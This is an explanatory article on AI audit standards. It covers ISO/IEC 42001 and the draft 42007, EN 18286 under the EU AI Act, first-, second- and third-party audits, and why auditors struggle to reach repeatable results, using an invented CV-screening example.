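# AI audit standards: what they must specify and why repeatable results are hard to get

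## What an AI audit standard is

An AI audit standard is a document that settles, before an audit begins, what the auditor will examine, which requirements apply, what counts as evidence and what may be claimed in a certificate. An audit is a systematic, documented examination of evidence to decide how far an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated requirements. The main standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish jointly on information technology. Using them is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

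Researchers and journalists use the word "audit" more loosely. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) includes among AI audits an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica that revealed racial bias in COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica's reporters chose their own question and measure of bias, which an auditor working to a standard cannot do. Under ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO/IEC, 2020), the field's vocabulary standard, the requirements must exist before the audit starts so that the auditor knows what information to look for.

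### Three audits of one product

Suppose a company sells a supermarket chain software that scores job applicants' CVs against a vacancy and passes the highest-scoring ones to a recruiter. When the software makes mistakes, people miss out on jobs. Verma and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act classifies hiring systems as high-risk.

The vendor can audit the product itself. Its staff run a set of test CVs through the software, compare the shares of men and women who reach the shortlist, review records of how the training data was compiled, and write up the results against a list of requirements. If the results satisfy the vendor, it can issue a statement of conformity, called a declaration in ISO/IEC 17000. The audit is still a first-party activity if a consultant does it under the vendor's control. Self-assessment is a good way to find faults before release, but Verma and colleagues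 report that outsiders seldom regard it as credible or independent, partly because companies conduct internal audits so differently and partly because they rarely share the results.

The supermarket chain can also audit its supplier, before it signs the contract or when the contract comes up for renewal. Its questions will be narrower, such as whether the scores are reliable for drivers and shelf-stackers and for CVs in the languages its applicants use, and what happens when an applicant complains. This is a second-party audit because the chain has a user's interest in the product, and it remains one if the chain sends an outside firm in its place. ISO/IEC 17000's examples of second parties also include consumer organisations and regulators who act to protect consumers. A statement that results from a second-party audit has no special name. Often the chain issues no statement and simply buys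 the product, asks for changes or decides not to buy, so other employers learn nothing from the audit.

To get a result that strangers can rely on, the vendor goes to a certification body that is independent of the vendor and has no user's interest in the product. This makes the audit a third-party activity. The audit will probably cover the vendor's AI management system (AIMS), which is the set of policies, responsibilities, processes and records it uses to govern its AI. The auditors read the policies, interview the people responsible and sample the records, perhaps including the file on a complaint that the software marks down career breaks. They compare all this with ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for such management systems, and record a nonconformity wherever the vendor fails a requirement. If the certification body decides that the vendor meets the standard, it issues a certificate and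 returns at intervals to check that the certificate is still justified. The certificate covers how the vendor manages its AI work and does not rate how well the software ranks CVs.

### The vocabulary of conformity assessment

All three audits are forms of conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC 17000 defines as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A finding that the vendor does not meet the requirements is as much a result as a pass.

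The object of conformity assessment is whatever the requirements apply to, which may be a product, a process, a service, a set of data, a claim, a person, an organisation, or some combination of these. In the CV-screening example, it could be the vendor's management system, one numbered version of the software, the training data, or the sales brochure's promise of fair shortlists. AI systems are hard even to describe consistently. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 26741*, a proposal for a new standard on which the British standards body invited comments, says that descriptions of AI systems vary in structure, terminology and level of detail, which makes it hard to compare the outcomes of different assessment bodies. Two certifiers could therefore audit different things under the same product name. One might assess only the scoring model, while another might include the step that turns a PDF into text and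 the recruiter who reads the list.

A specified requirement is a need or expectation stated in, for example, a regulation, a standard or a technical specification. It can be detailed, such as a minimum ratio between the shortlisting rates of women and men on a given set of CVs, or general, such as a duty to manage unwanted bias. A scheme is the set of rules and procedures that describes the objects to be assessed, identifies the requirements and provides the assessment method. Every scheme has an owner, which may be a government authority, a trade association or a certification body.

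The method may combine testing, inspection and auditing. Testing means following a procedure to determine a characteristic of the object, as when a laboratory measures the shortlisting rate for women on 5,000 test CVs. Inspection means examining the object against detailed requirements, or against general ones using professional judgement. Auditing means gathering information about the object and evaluating it objectively to establish how far the object fulfils the requirements. Somebody then reviews whether the evidence is adequate, decides whether it demonstrates conformity and, if it does, issues a statement saying so.

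In certification, a third party issues such a statement. The statement's scope is the range of objects or characteristics it covers, so a certificate for the vendor's London office covers a development team elsewhere only if the scope includes that team. The statement conveys an assurance but does not by itself give any contractual or legal guarantee. Surveillance means systematically repeating assessment activities to keep the statement valid. If the object no longer meets the requirements, the issuing body can suspend the statement temporarily or withdraw it.

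### From accreditation body to client

The supermarket chain cannot easily tell a careful certification body from a careless one. Accreditation is meant to solve this problem. It is a formal statement, also by a third party, that a certification body or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in carrying out particular assessment activities.

The chain of checks for the CV-screening vendor has three levels. At the top, accreditation bodies evaluate one another against ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for their own work. Since 1 January 2026, a single worldwide organisation has overseen these evaluations, replacing the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and its counterpart for laboratories (IAF, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations*, 2025). At the second level, a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United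 Kingdom or DAkkS in Germany, assesses the certification body. ISO/IEC 17021-1 contains the general rules for certifiers of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds the rules for AI. Both certifiers and the accreditation bodies that assess them are meant to use ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025). At the bottom, the certification body audits the vendor against ISO/IEC 42001.

Mutual recognition agreements allow certificates to be accepted across borders. UKAS describes the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". An employer in Singapore should be able to rely on a certificate from a UKAS-accredited certifier without a second audit. However, the accreditation body judges only whether the certifier is fit to do the work. It does not repeat the audit of the vendor or test the software. Certification, by definition, does not require accreditation, so an independent firm that nobody has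 accredited can still issue something it calls a certificate. A buyer therefore has reason to look for the accreditation mark as well as the certifier's name.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

Accreditation is meant to make work consistent, and measurement science has two terms for consistency. ISO 5725-1 (ISO, 2023) starts from the fact that tests on presumably identical items in presumably identical circumstances generally do not give identical results.

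Repeatability is how closely independent results agree when the same operator applies the same method to identical items, in the same place, with the same equipment, within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when the method and the items stay the same but the facility, the operator and the equipment differ. A method's results vary least under repeatability conditions and most under reproducibility conditions.

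The basic model behind these definitions splits a single result y into three terms:

y = m + B + e

Here m is the general mean for the item, B is the amount by which a particular laboratory tends to sit above or below that mean, and e is the random error of the individual test. When one laboratory repeats its own test, B stays put and only e varies. When laboratories differ, both vary, so the variances add:

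σ_R² = σ_L² + σ_r²

where σ_R is the reproducibility standard deviation, σ_L the standard deviation of B between laboratories, and σ_r the repeatability standard deviation.

Some invented figures show why the distinction matters. Suppose several laboratories measure the ratio of women's to men's shortlisting rates in the CV-screening software. Results within one laboratory have a standard deviation of 0.01. Differences between laboratories contribute a further standard deviation of 0.03, perhaps because they convert PDFs to text in different ways. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 95 per cent of pairs of results from the same laboratory will differ by less than about 0.03 (1.96 × √2 × 0.01), and 95 per cent of pairs from different laboratories by less than about 0.09. A laboratory that only repeats its own test would therefore think its result about three times as precise as it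 is.

An audit is repeatable if the same team, applying the same method to the same system under the same conditions, gets the same result, and reproducible if a different team does. ISO 5725-1 uses both terms, but it covers only methods that give a single value on a continuous scale. An auditor's verdict that a company's oversight of its suppliers is inadequate isn't such a value and so has no standard deviation.

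A certificate is based on one audit, so anyone who relies on it has to assume that the same auditors would reach the same verdict if they audited the unchanged system again, and that another competent certifier would have reached it too. If certifiers would disagree, the outcome depends on which one the client hired.

### Who writes the standards

Subcommittee 42 of ISO and IEC's joint technical committee on information technology (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42) handles the international work on AI. It first met in Beijing in April 2018. Its members are national standards bodies, which send experts to its working groups. The subcommittee's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2025) lists 75 national bodies, 49 participating and 26 observing, and more than 800 individual experts. By then, the subcommittee had published 40 documents and had 61 projects under way, 17 of them added within the year. By July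 2026, it had 44 published and 48 in development, according to a count by Luxembourg's standards body in Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026).

SC 42 specialises in AI, but expertise in certification also lies with CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment, which produced the vocabulary of ISO/IEC 17000 and writes rules for certifiers and laboratories in every industry. The two committees therefore set up a joint working group, JWG 6, to draft guidance on schemes for AI systems. Their draft, ISO/IEC 42007, was open for comment through the national bodies until 3 November 2026, according to *International Standards on AI*, an overview by OIML, the international organisation for legal metrology. Accreditation bodies also take part, including DAkkS, which is helping to write the document.

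In Europe, a second committee writes standards that can acquire legal force. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, set up their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in 2021, and it now writes standards for the AI Act at the European Commission's request. The Commission checks each finished standard against the Act. If the text reflects the law accurately, a reference in the EU's Official Journal gives it "presumption of conformity", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that the Commission announced the first reference for the quality management of high-risk AI, for EN 18286, on 19 October 2026. JTC 21 can also adopt international standards, and in November 2025 it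 submitted ISO/IEC 42001 to a European enquiry, in which national members comment on a draft.

The European committee has been late, and its parent bodies have shortened the usual process to catch up. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked it to form a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts. They also allowed a standard with a positive enquiry to skip the formal vote, leaving any comments from the enquiry for the next version. CEN and CENELEC call the measures exceptional and temporary, and say that the enquiry stays open to all national members and stakeholders. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho still pressed the Commission for more openness. Who takes part in the drafting matters more here than for an ordinary voluntary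 standard, because a few dozen pages of technical text can decide what a company must do to comply with the Act.

### The main documents

The vendor, its certifier and the owner of a scheme each need different documents.

| Document | Job | State |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Guides organisations in assessing how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society | Published May 2025 |
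| ISO/IEC 42006 | Sets rules for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems | Published July 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42007 | Guides those who design and run conformity assessment schemes for AI systems | Draft, 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 5259 series | Covers the measurement, management and governance of data quality for analytics and machine learning | Published in parts |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Covers the testing of AI systems | In development, July 2026 |

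## Choosing whether to audit the organisation or the AI system

Anyone writing an audit standard must first decide whether its requirements apply to the organisation or the AI system. A management system audit checks whether an organisation governs its AI properly, while a product audit checks whether a particular AI system has stated properties, such as accuracy above a given level. The choice determines what evidence the auditor needs and what the auditor can certify. A buyer who sees only "certified AI" in a brochure cannot tell which kind of audit took place.

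International standards covered the organisation first, with ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023. Six months later, the American standards institute ANSI proposed the document that became ISO/IEC 42007. According to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024), certification to ISO/IEC 42001 was already well under way, and the next step was product certification, in which "specific AI systems themselves become the object of conformity assessment". The proposal treats AI systems as intangible products, processes or services, so the CV-screening software would count even if the vendor sold it only as an online subscription.

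### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The certification body DQS says in its guide *ISO 42001 Explained* that any organisation that provides, develops or uses AI systems can apply ISO/IEC 42001, whatever its size or sector. Both the supermarket chain and the vendor could therefore seek a certificate. The standard has the same outline as ISO's other management system standards, which makes it easier to combine with ISO 9001 on quality or ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, according to *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* by DNV, another certifier. Clauses 1 to 3 cover scope, references and definitions, and clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements.

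Clause 4, on context, requires the vendor to work out which laws, customers and affected people matter to its AI work, what role it plays, and which parts of the business the management system will cover. Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Clause 6, on planning, requires the vendor to assess the risks of its AI, decide how to treat them, consider the possible consequences for individuals and society, and set objectives. Clause 7, on support, covers resources, competent staff, communication and documents. Clause 8, on operation, requires the vendor to carry out its plans and repeat the risk and impact assessments at set intervals or when something significant changes. Clause 9 requires it to measure how well the management system works, audit itself and report the results to management. Clause 10 requires it to correct nonconformities,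 deal with their causes and keep improving the system.

Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures for dealing with risk. Nine cover the life cycle of an AI system, from design requirements through testing to event logs. Five cover data and five cover resources. Four cover impact assessment, and another four cover information for users and other interested parties. Policies, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers have three controls each, and internal organisation has two.

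An organisation that wants a certificate has to satisfy all the clauses, but it has some freedom over the controls. It sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, chooses the controls it needs, and then compares them with Annex A to check for omissions. It can add controls of its own or leave some out. A company that only uses bought-in AI, for example, might exclude some of the controls on design. The organisation records these decisions and its reasons in a statement of applicability, and the auditor judges whether the reasons are sound.

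Under ISO/IEC 42001, the vendor also chooses its own objectives. They must fit its AI policy and be measurable where practicable, and the vendor must monitor them. The standard does not set a minimum level of accuracy or fairness.

### What the certificate shows about the system's behaviour

Suppose two vendors sell CV-screening software. The first aims to keep women's shortlisting rate at no less than 95 per cent of men's, and the second sets its target at 80 per cent. Both measure the ratio every quarter, record the result and investigate when they miss their target. If neither target conflicts with a legal duty or the vendor's own policy, both vendors can conform to ISO/IEC 42001, and an employer comparing their certificates will see no difference. A vendor that misses its target can also conform if it notices the failure and follows its procedures for dealing with it.

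The certificate is still some indirect evidence of how the AI system behaves. If the auditors find that the vendor tests every release and has held back several that failed, a buyer has reason to expect fewer bad releases than from a vendor that tests nothing. The strength of this evidence depends on the vendor's pass mark, which usually isn't on the certificate.

Certification bodies describe certification differently. DNV tells clients that a certificate demonstrates "best-practice process governance". This description is generous, because the certificate shows conformity with a standard that lets clients choose their own objectives. TÜV NORD is more cautious and warns on its *ISO/IEC 42001* page that certification does not automatically fulfil all legal requirements.

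A product audit, by contrast, can show that version 4.2 of the software reached a ratio of 0.93 on a given set of CVs, but it may not show whether anyone at the vendor reads complaints or whether version 4.3 will get the same scrutiny.

The two audits also require different competence. Certifiers of management systems work to ISO/IEC 17021-1, certifiers of products to ISO/IEC 17065 and testing laboratories to ISO/IEC 17025. Accreditation for one of these activities does not cover the others, so buyers need to check which ones a certifier is accredited for.

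### Describing the system

An AI system is harder to delimit than an organisation, which usually has a legal name and an address, because someone has to decide what the system includes. ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), the draft attached to ANSI's proposal, gives scheme owners non-binding guidance on making that decision. Under this guidance, a scheme owner should have a process for identifying the system unambiguously, much as evaluators of secure IT products first define a "target of evaluation". The owner can name the eligible systems or let applicants describe their own within limits that the scheme sets.

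The draft gives eight things to identify. The right-hand column applies them to the CV-screening software.

| What to identify | Possible answer for the CV-screening software |
|---|---|
| Objectives of the system | Rank applicants by how well they fit a vacancy |
| Intended purpose, results and use | Help trained recruiters to shortlist drivers and shelf-stackers, and not to decide promotions |
| Life-cycle stages | Testing, deployment and operation |
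| Components, if the scheme assesses them separately | The scoring model and the step that turns PDFs into text |
| Relationship with any management system | The vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
| Inputs | CVs in English and Polish, and whether the auditor will assess their quality |
| Outputs | A score from 0 to 100, and what the recruiter does with it |
| Properties | Accuracy, bias and fairness, traceability |

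Several of these entries can change the outcome of an audit. If the scheme covers only the scoring model, the auditor will miss any CVs that the PDF converter scrambles before the model reads them. The description of intended use can cover how competent the users are and whether some of them, such as children, are vulnerable. It can also set limits beyond which the certificate doesn't cover use of the system. The output matters because the risk depends partly on how much a person decides. A recruiter who reads every CV and glances at the score decides more than one who never sees the CVs that score below 60, and under the draft the scheme owner should choose assessment activities accordingly.

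The draft lists the things to identify but doesn't specify how to describe them. BSI says this is the reason for a separate proposal, ISO/IEC NP 26741, which would require every description of an AI system to contain certain minimum elements.

### The list of properties

The last and longest entry in the draft's list gives 25 candidate properties in alphabetical order. They fall into rough groups. Many concern how well the system works: accuracy, reliability, robustness, resilience, availability, predictability, quality, suitability and usability. Safety, security, privacy, truthfulness, trustworthiness, and bias and fairness have more to do with the people it affects. Transparency, explainability, traceability, verifiability and controllability determine how far anyone can check or control it. The rest are practical matters for those who run it: compatibility, interoperability, portability,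 maintainability and the efficient use of resources such as energy and memory. The introduction adds five properties of a system in use, including effectiveness and user satisfaction.

One early reader objected that it would be "near impossible and take forever" to evaluate a system for every property. The drafters replied that scheme owners would pick only a few, according to risk, and that the long list was meant to ensure that everyone used the same name for the same property. They expected the list to shrink as the working group debated it. A property could stay on the list only if someone could describe it in a measurable and assessable way, because otherwise there would be no specified requirement to assess.

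That condition will be hard to meet for some entries. A laboratory can measure availability as the percentage of time the software is running, but trustworthiness and quality are broader terms that each overlap with half the other entries. The draft does not specify how to assess any of them. A table in its annex has a row for each property, but the columns for description, common controls, assessment methods and reference standards are all blank.

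Letting scheme owners choose which properties to cover is sensible, but it means that one AI product certificate could cover security and availability while another covers bias and explainability. The draft suggests that a certificate include the requirements the system met, its intended uses and users, and any uses for which it is not intended. It doesn't suggest a separate entry for the properties, so a reader would have to look up the listed requirements to find out what the auditor had examined.

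### The dispute over joint certification

Each kind of audit leaves out what the other covers, so a scheme could require both. The drafters called this "joint certification". The scheme certifies the AI system as a product and certifies the organisation's management system against ISO/IEC 42001. Auditors can use the Annex A controls as requirements when they examine the system. Colleagues in conformity assessment disagreed about this, and the ISO/IEC draft records four views.

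Supporters thought that certifying both the product and the management system gave the strongest grounds for trust. In the CV-screening case, a product certificate would show the supermarket chain that the tested version shortlists women and men at similar rates. The management system certificate would give the chain reason to believe that the vendor will notice if the rates diverge in a later version.

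Some critics accepted the idea of a joint scheme but objected to its name. They argued that many long-standing product schemes already assess the manufacturer's management system and issue an ordinary product certificate, so a new label would confuse the market. The drafters were willing to give up the name, but replied that those schemes may just accept the manufacturer's existing management system certificate, whereas auditors in a joint scheme would closely examine individual controls while evaluating the product.

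Other critics did not want to rely on management systems at all. An organisation sets its own objectives and assesses its own risks, so the result may fall short of what stakeholders would accept, as with the vendor that was content with 80 per cent. These critics wanted a scheme to set requirements for the AI system and assess the system against them.

Another objection was that giving ISO/IEC 42001 such a prominent place would make the framework less flexible for schemes that have to follow the separate requirements in the AI Act and the European Commission's request for standards. The drafters pointed out that international guidance must also serve countries without AI regulation, where the first schemes will probably be voluntary.

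The point about self-chosen objectives is the most serious for anyone who relies on a certificate. It is a good reason not to accept a management system certificate in place of a product audit, but it does not rule out using both. A joint scheme could set the minimum shortlisting ratio itself and use the management system audit to assess whether the vendor is likely to keep to it.

The worry about the name "joint certification" has some support in the market. The French certifier LNE already uses the phrase in *ISO 42001 certification*, meaning ISO/IEC 42001 together with its own certificate for AI processes. Both concern how an organisation works, so a buyer who understood the phrase as the drafters did would wrongly expect the AI system to be certified.

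The text has changed since the 2024 draft, so that draft's 25 properties and four views show what the drafters were considering but may not match the final standard. ISO and IEC registered the project in November 2024, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *ISO/IEC AWI 42007*, and began a ballot on a committee draft on 20 November 2025, according to *ISO/IEC CD 42007* from ISS, the Serbian standards body. The Draft International Standard, on which national bodies comment and vote, followed in August 2026. The German enquiry on it closed on 3 November, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026). DIN Media's sales page, *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), lists this version at 24 pages, against 38 for the 2024 draft. DAkkS expects publication in late 2027.

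### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not satisfy the AI Act

In the European Union, a company's choice of standard has legal consequences. Article 40 of the AI Act, as quoted in the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act main document and annexes*, grants a presumption of conformity only for requirements covered by standards referenced in the Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001 is not referenced there, so a certificate does not oblige an authority to presume conformity. If JTC 21 adopts it as a European standard after the enquiry that began in November 2025, that alone will not change its legal effect.

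AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the standard concentrates on an organisation's practices, while the EU AI Act covers the development and deployment of individual AI systems and emphasises product safety. A company could conform to ISO/IEC 42001 using its own risk criteria and still exceed the risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that the Act allows.

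JTC 21 therefore wrote its own standard. In 2024, it declined to develop two other standards, on risk management and trustworthiness, jointly with ISO and IEC because of "the specificities of the European context", according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). At about the same time, it approved work on what became EN 18286, a quality management standard for the purposes of the Act.

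CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, EN 18286 took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. That was five days before the announcement that Ingenieros.es reported.

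### What EN 18286 requires instead

EN 18286 is for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector, and mainly for those that put high-risk systems on the market or into service, according to BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026). Its drafters designed it to cover Article 17 of the Act, as adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter article on the draft, explains. Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system with, among other things:

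- a strategy for complying with the Act, including how the provider will handle modifications to the system
- procedures for design, development, testing and validation
- procedures for managing data and risks
- monitoring of the system after sale and reporting of serious incidents
- record-keeping, and a framework that makes named staff and managers accountable.

*The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, describes how the October 2025 draft turned these duties into controls on governance, documentation and evidence that a company can implement and an auditor can check.

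Much of this would be familiar to a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The main difference is that a vendor working to ISO/IEC 42001 checks its processes against objectives it set itself, while one working to EN 18286 has to organise its processes so that its product complies with the Act.

However, EN 18286 still sets requirements for the organisation. The requirements for the AI system are in Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A vendor that follows EN 18286 will have procedures for meeting these requirements, but it gets no presumption that its software is accurate enough. To show that it is, the vendor needs other harmonised standards or its own evidence.

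### Who assesses a high-risk system

The Act requires an assessment of both the organisation and the system, and the type of system determines who carries it out. Under the procedure called internal control, the provider carries out the whole assessment itself, which makes it a first-party assessment. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines the technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the requirements, and checks that the design process and the monitoring plan match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, and no one else issues a certificate.

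The alternative is assessment by a notified body, an independent conformity assessment body that a national authority has designated. It examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and it can test the AI system itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. This is close to what supporters of joint certification wanted, except that the requirements come from the law.

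| High-risk AI system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III other than biometrics, such as hiring, education and credit assessment | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems listed in Annex III | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, which may be a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

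The CV-screening vendor can therefore assess itself, even though the Act classes its software as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms that, among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve notified bodies. These systems identify people remotely, sort them into categories by their biometric data, or recognise emotions. Their providers can avoid a notified body only by applying standards that cover the requirements for the AI system, which EN 18286 does not do. If neither those standards nor the Commission's substitute, known as common specifications, are available in December 2027, every provider of such a system will need a notified body.

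For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law, and the assessment must also cover the EU AI Act's requirements for the AI system and the quality management system. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip third-party assessment if it applies harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system. A product that falls under both Annex I and Annex III follows the Annex I route.

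The same regulation set the dates in the table. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Its recitals attribute the delay to late standards and to member states that had not yet set up the necessary authorities. Hiring software is among the uses for which the rules were delayed until December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

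For some products, the delay will last much longer. The Act's high-risk rules apply to a system on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A vendor that starts selling CV-screening software to supermarkets in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design could keep selling it without ever carrying out the assessment.

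## Writing requirements that an auditor can check

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to reach an appropriate level of robustness, which means that it keeps working acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. An auditor cannot check the CV-screening software against this principle, because the article does not quantify "appropriate" or list the changes that count. Someone must first turn the principle into a specified requirement, worded precisely enough that two auditors working separately would examine the same thing and agree on what counts as a failure.

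The European Commission judges harmonised standards in much the same way. Its reply to the Ombudsman's inquiry into AI standards describes a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. (EN 18286 sets requirements for the company, presumably because Article 17 does too.) In February 2025, a dozen officials used the checklist to review every draft standard for the Act and found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems.

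### From principle to requirement

A poor requirement for the CV-screening software might be: "The system shall be robust to differences in how applicants present their CVs." Two auditors could apply this requirement correctly and reach opposite results. One saves 20 CVs as PDFs, sees that the software scores them all, and records conformity. The other scans 500 CVs, finds that 40 of them drop below the shortlisting score of 60, and records a nonconformity.

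The version below leaves them much less to disagree about. Its figures are invented.

| Part | Checkable version |
|---|---|
| Claim | From file upload to displayed score, version 4.2 puts a CV on the same side of the shortlisting score of 60 whatever its file format |
| Conditions of use | CVs in English or Polish for driver and shelf-stacker vacancies, as Word files, PDFs with selectable text, or scans of at least 200 dots per inch; no photographs or handwriting |
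| Measure | Share of CVs that cross the score of 60, in either direction, when the tester converts the Word original to a PDF or a scan |
| Threshold | At most 2 per cent for each combination of format and language |
| Minimum evidence | 1,000 CVs in each language, all from the past year and none from the training data, with a log of every file, score, software version and setting |
| Who supplies it | The vendor provides the software and a pool of 10,000 CVs; the auditor draws the sample, converts the files and runs the test |
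| Reassessment | After any change to the scoring model, file converter or shortlisting score, or before the vendor accepts a new language or format |

The claim identifies what is being audited and how it should behave. In this case, the claim covers the whole path from upload to score, including the file converter. Its terms need definitions because people can use the same word for different things. The European Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for meeting Article 17 of the EU AI Act, partly because the standard and the Act use different concepts of "risk".

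The conditions of use matter because robustness to one change is not evidence of robustness to another. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) give the example of an image classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy when a tester adds a stated amount of noise. Blur and fog need separate tests. The researchers also want auditors to justify any exclusions. If many applicants for driving jobs photograph their CVs with a phone, a requirement that excludes photographs misses the applicants most likely to have trouble.

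The choice of measure can hide a failure. If scanning scrambles 3 CVs in 100 and each loses 50 points, the average score falls by only 1.5 points, although three people may have lost their chance of an interview. Combining results across formats can also hide a failure. Suppose 90 per cent of CVs arrive as ordinary PDFs and 10 per cent as scans. If 1 per cent of the PDFs and 11 per cent of the scans cross the interview cut-off, the overall rate is 2 per cent and the software would pass.

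A threshold needs a decision rule for results so close to the limit that chance could have pushed them past it. It also needs a large enough sample, because with 50 CVs in each language, one CV would account for the entire 2 per cent. The log lets another auditor repeat the test with the same version and settings.

The requirement has the auditor draw the sample of test CVs because the vendor could pick tidy ones. Even the vendor may lack access to some evidence, for instance if it buys the file converter from another company. Two practitioners raised this problem in a survey by Owotogbe and colleagues, who then added a requirement that auditors identify such outside components and state how limited access to them restricts the conclusion.

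The last row lists events instead of using the phrase "significant change", which would bring back the original problem. A vendor could replace the file converter, decide that the change was insignificant and keep advertising the old result.

### Three attempts

ISO/IEC 42001 raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, since a single clause can contain several obligations. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) splits clauses 4 to 10 into 159 separate obligations, with one audit question for each. The method is for organisations whose AI controls physical machines. For each question, the assessor notes the evidence, judges how far the organisation meets the obligation and records how serious a failure would be. Software then checks 26 rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that fits determines the finding: conformity, an opportunity for improvement, a minor or major nonconformity,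 or "not assessed" where the evidence is insufficient. Separately, the assessor scores the practice from 0 to 4 on five aspects, including how well the organisation monitors it, improves it and coordinates it across the parts of the system.

They tried the method on documents they had written for an invented company, Meridian Robotics, which builds and runs mobile robots. Of the 159 answers, 143 were conforming, 8 were minor nonconformities, 7 were major ones and 1 was an opportunity for improvement. Only 49 of the 143 conforming answers (34 per cent) reached "high assurance", which required an average score of at least 2.5 for monitoring, improvement and coordination. Other definitions of "high assurance" gave between 22 and 46 per cent.

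The percentage of conforming answers is a poor summary of an audit. Meridian scored 90 per cent even though it did not monitor how its AI models performed in service and its management system did not cover the network that carries stop commands to its robots. The score was high partly because 127 of the 159 questions came under governance and only 32 under a technical part of the system.

Surve and colleagues also applied the questions to public records of an accident in October 2023. Another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by the company Cruise. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled over with the pedestrian still underneath. The records were enough to answer 51 questions, and 50 of the answers were nonconformities. Public accident reports focus on failures, so this result is weak evidence about Cruise's management as a whole. An outsider would need the company's own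 files to answer the other 108 questions, so much of ISO/IEC 42001 cannot be checked from public records.

Because the rules are fixed, two assessors who enter the same judgements will always get the same finding. Surve and colleagues did not test whether assessors would enter the same judgements. One analyst derived all the questions, and another analyst might have divided the clauses differently.

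Owotogbe and colleagues started from published research instead of a standard. From 74 of the 2,890 records they found, they derived 43 "meta-requirements", which apply to methods of auditing robustness rather than to AI systems. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each one on a five-point scale. Overall, 81 per cent of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree", and for 41 of the 43 requirements the share was at least three-quarters. The researchers added a forty-fourth requirement, on outside components, in response to the practitioners' comments.

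General statements are easier to agree with than to apply. One meta-requirement is that test data should "sufficiently cover relevant populations", and two auditors could disagree about what "sufficiently" and "relevant" mean. The respondents were a small share of the 1,720 people invited through GitHub and LinkedIn, and Owotogbe and colleagues have yet to evaluate the meta-requirements in real audits. The set is more useful as a checklist for someone writing a standard than as a standard.

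One literature search incidentally provided a small test of written criteria. Two researchers first screened titles and abstracts, mostly on plain facts such as language, date and length. Their agreement was 0.88 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.74 for the full texts, where they had to judge whether a study dealt with robustness and was relevant to audits. The change in criteria may not be the only reason for the drop, because the first screening had already removed the easy cases.

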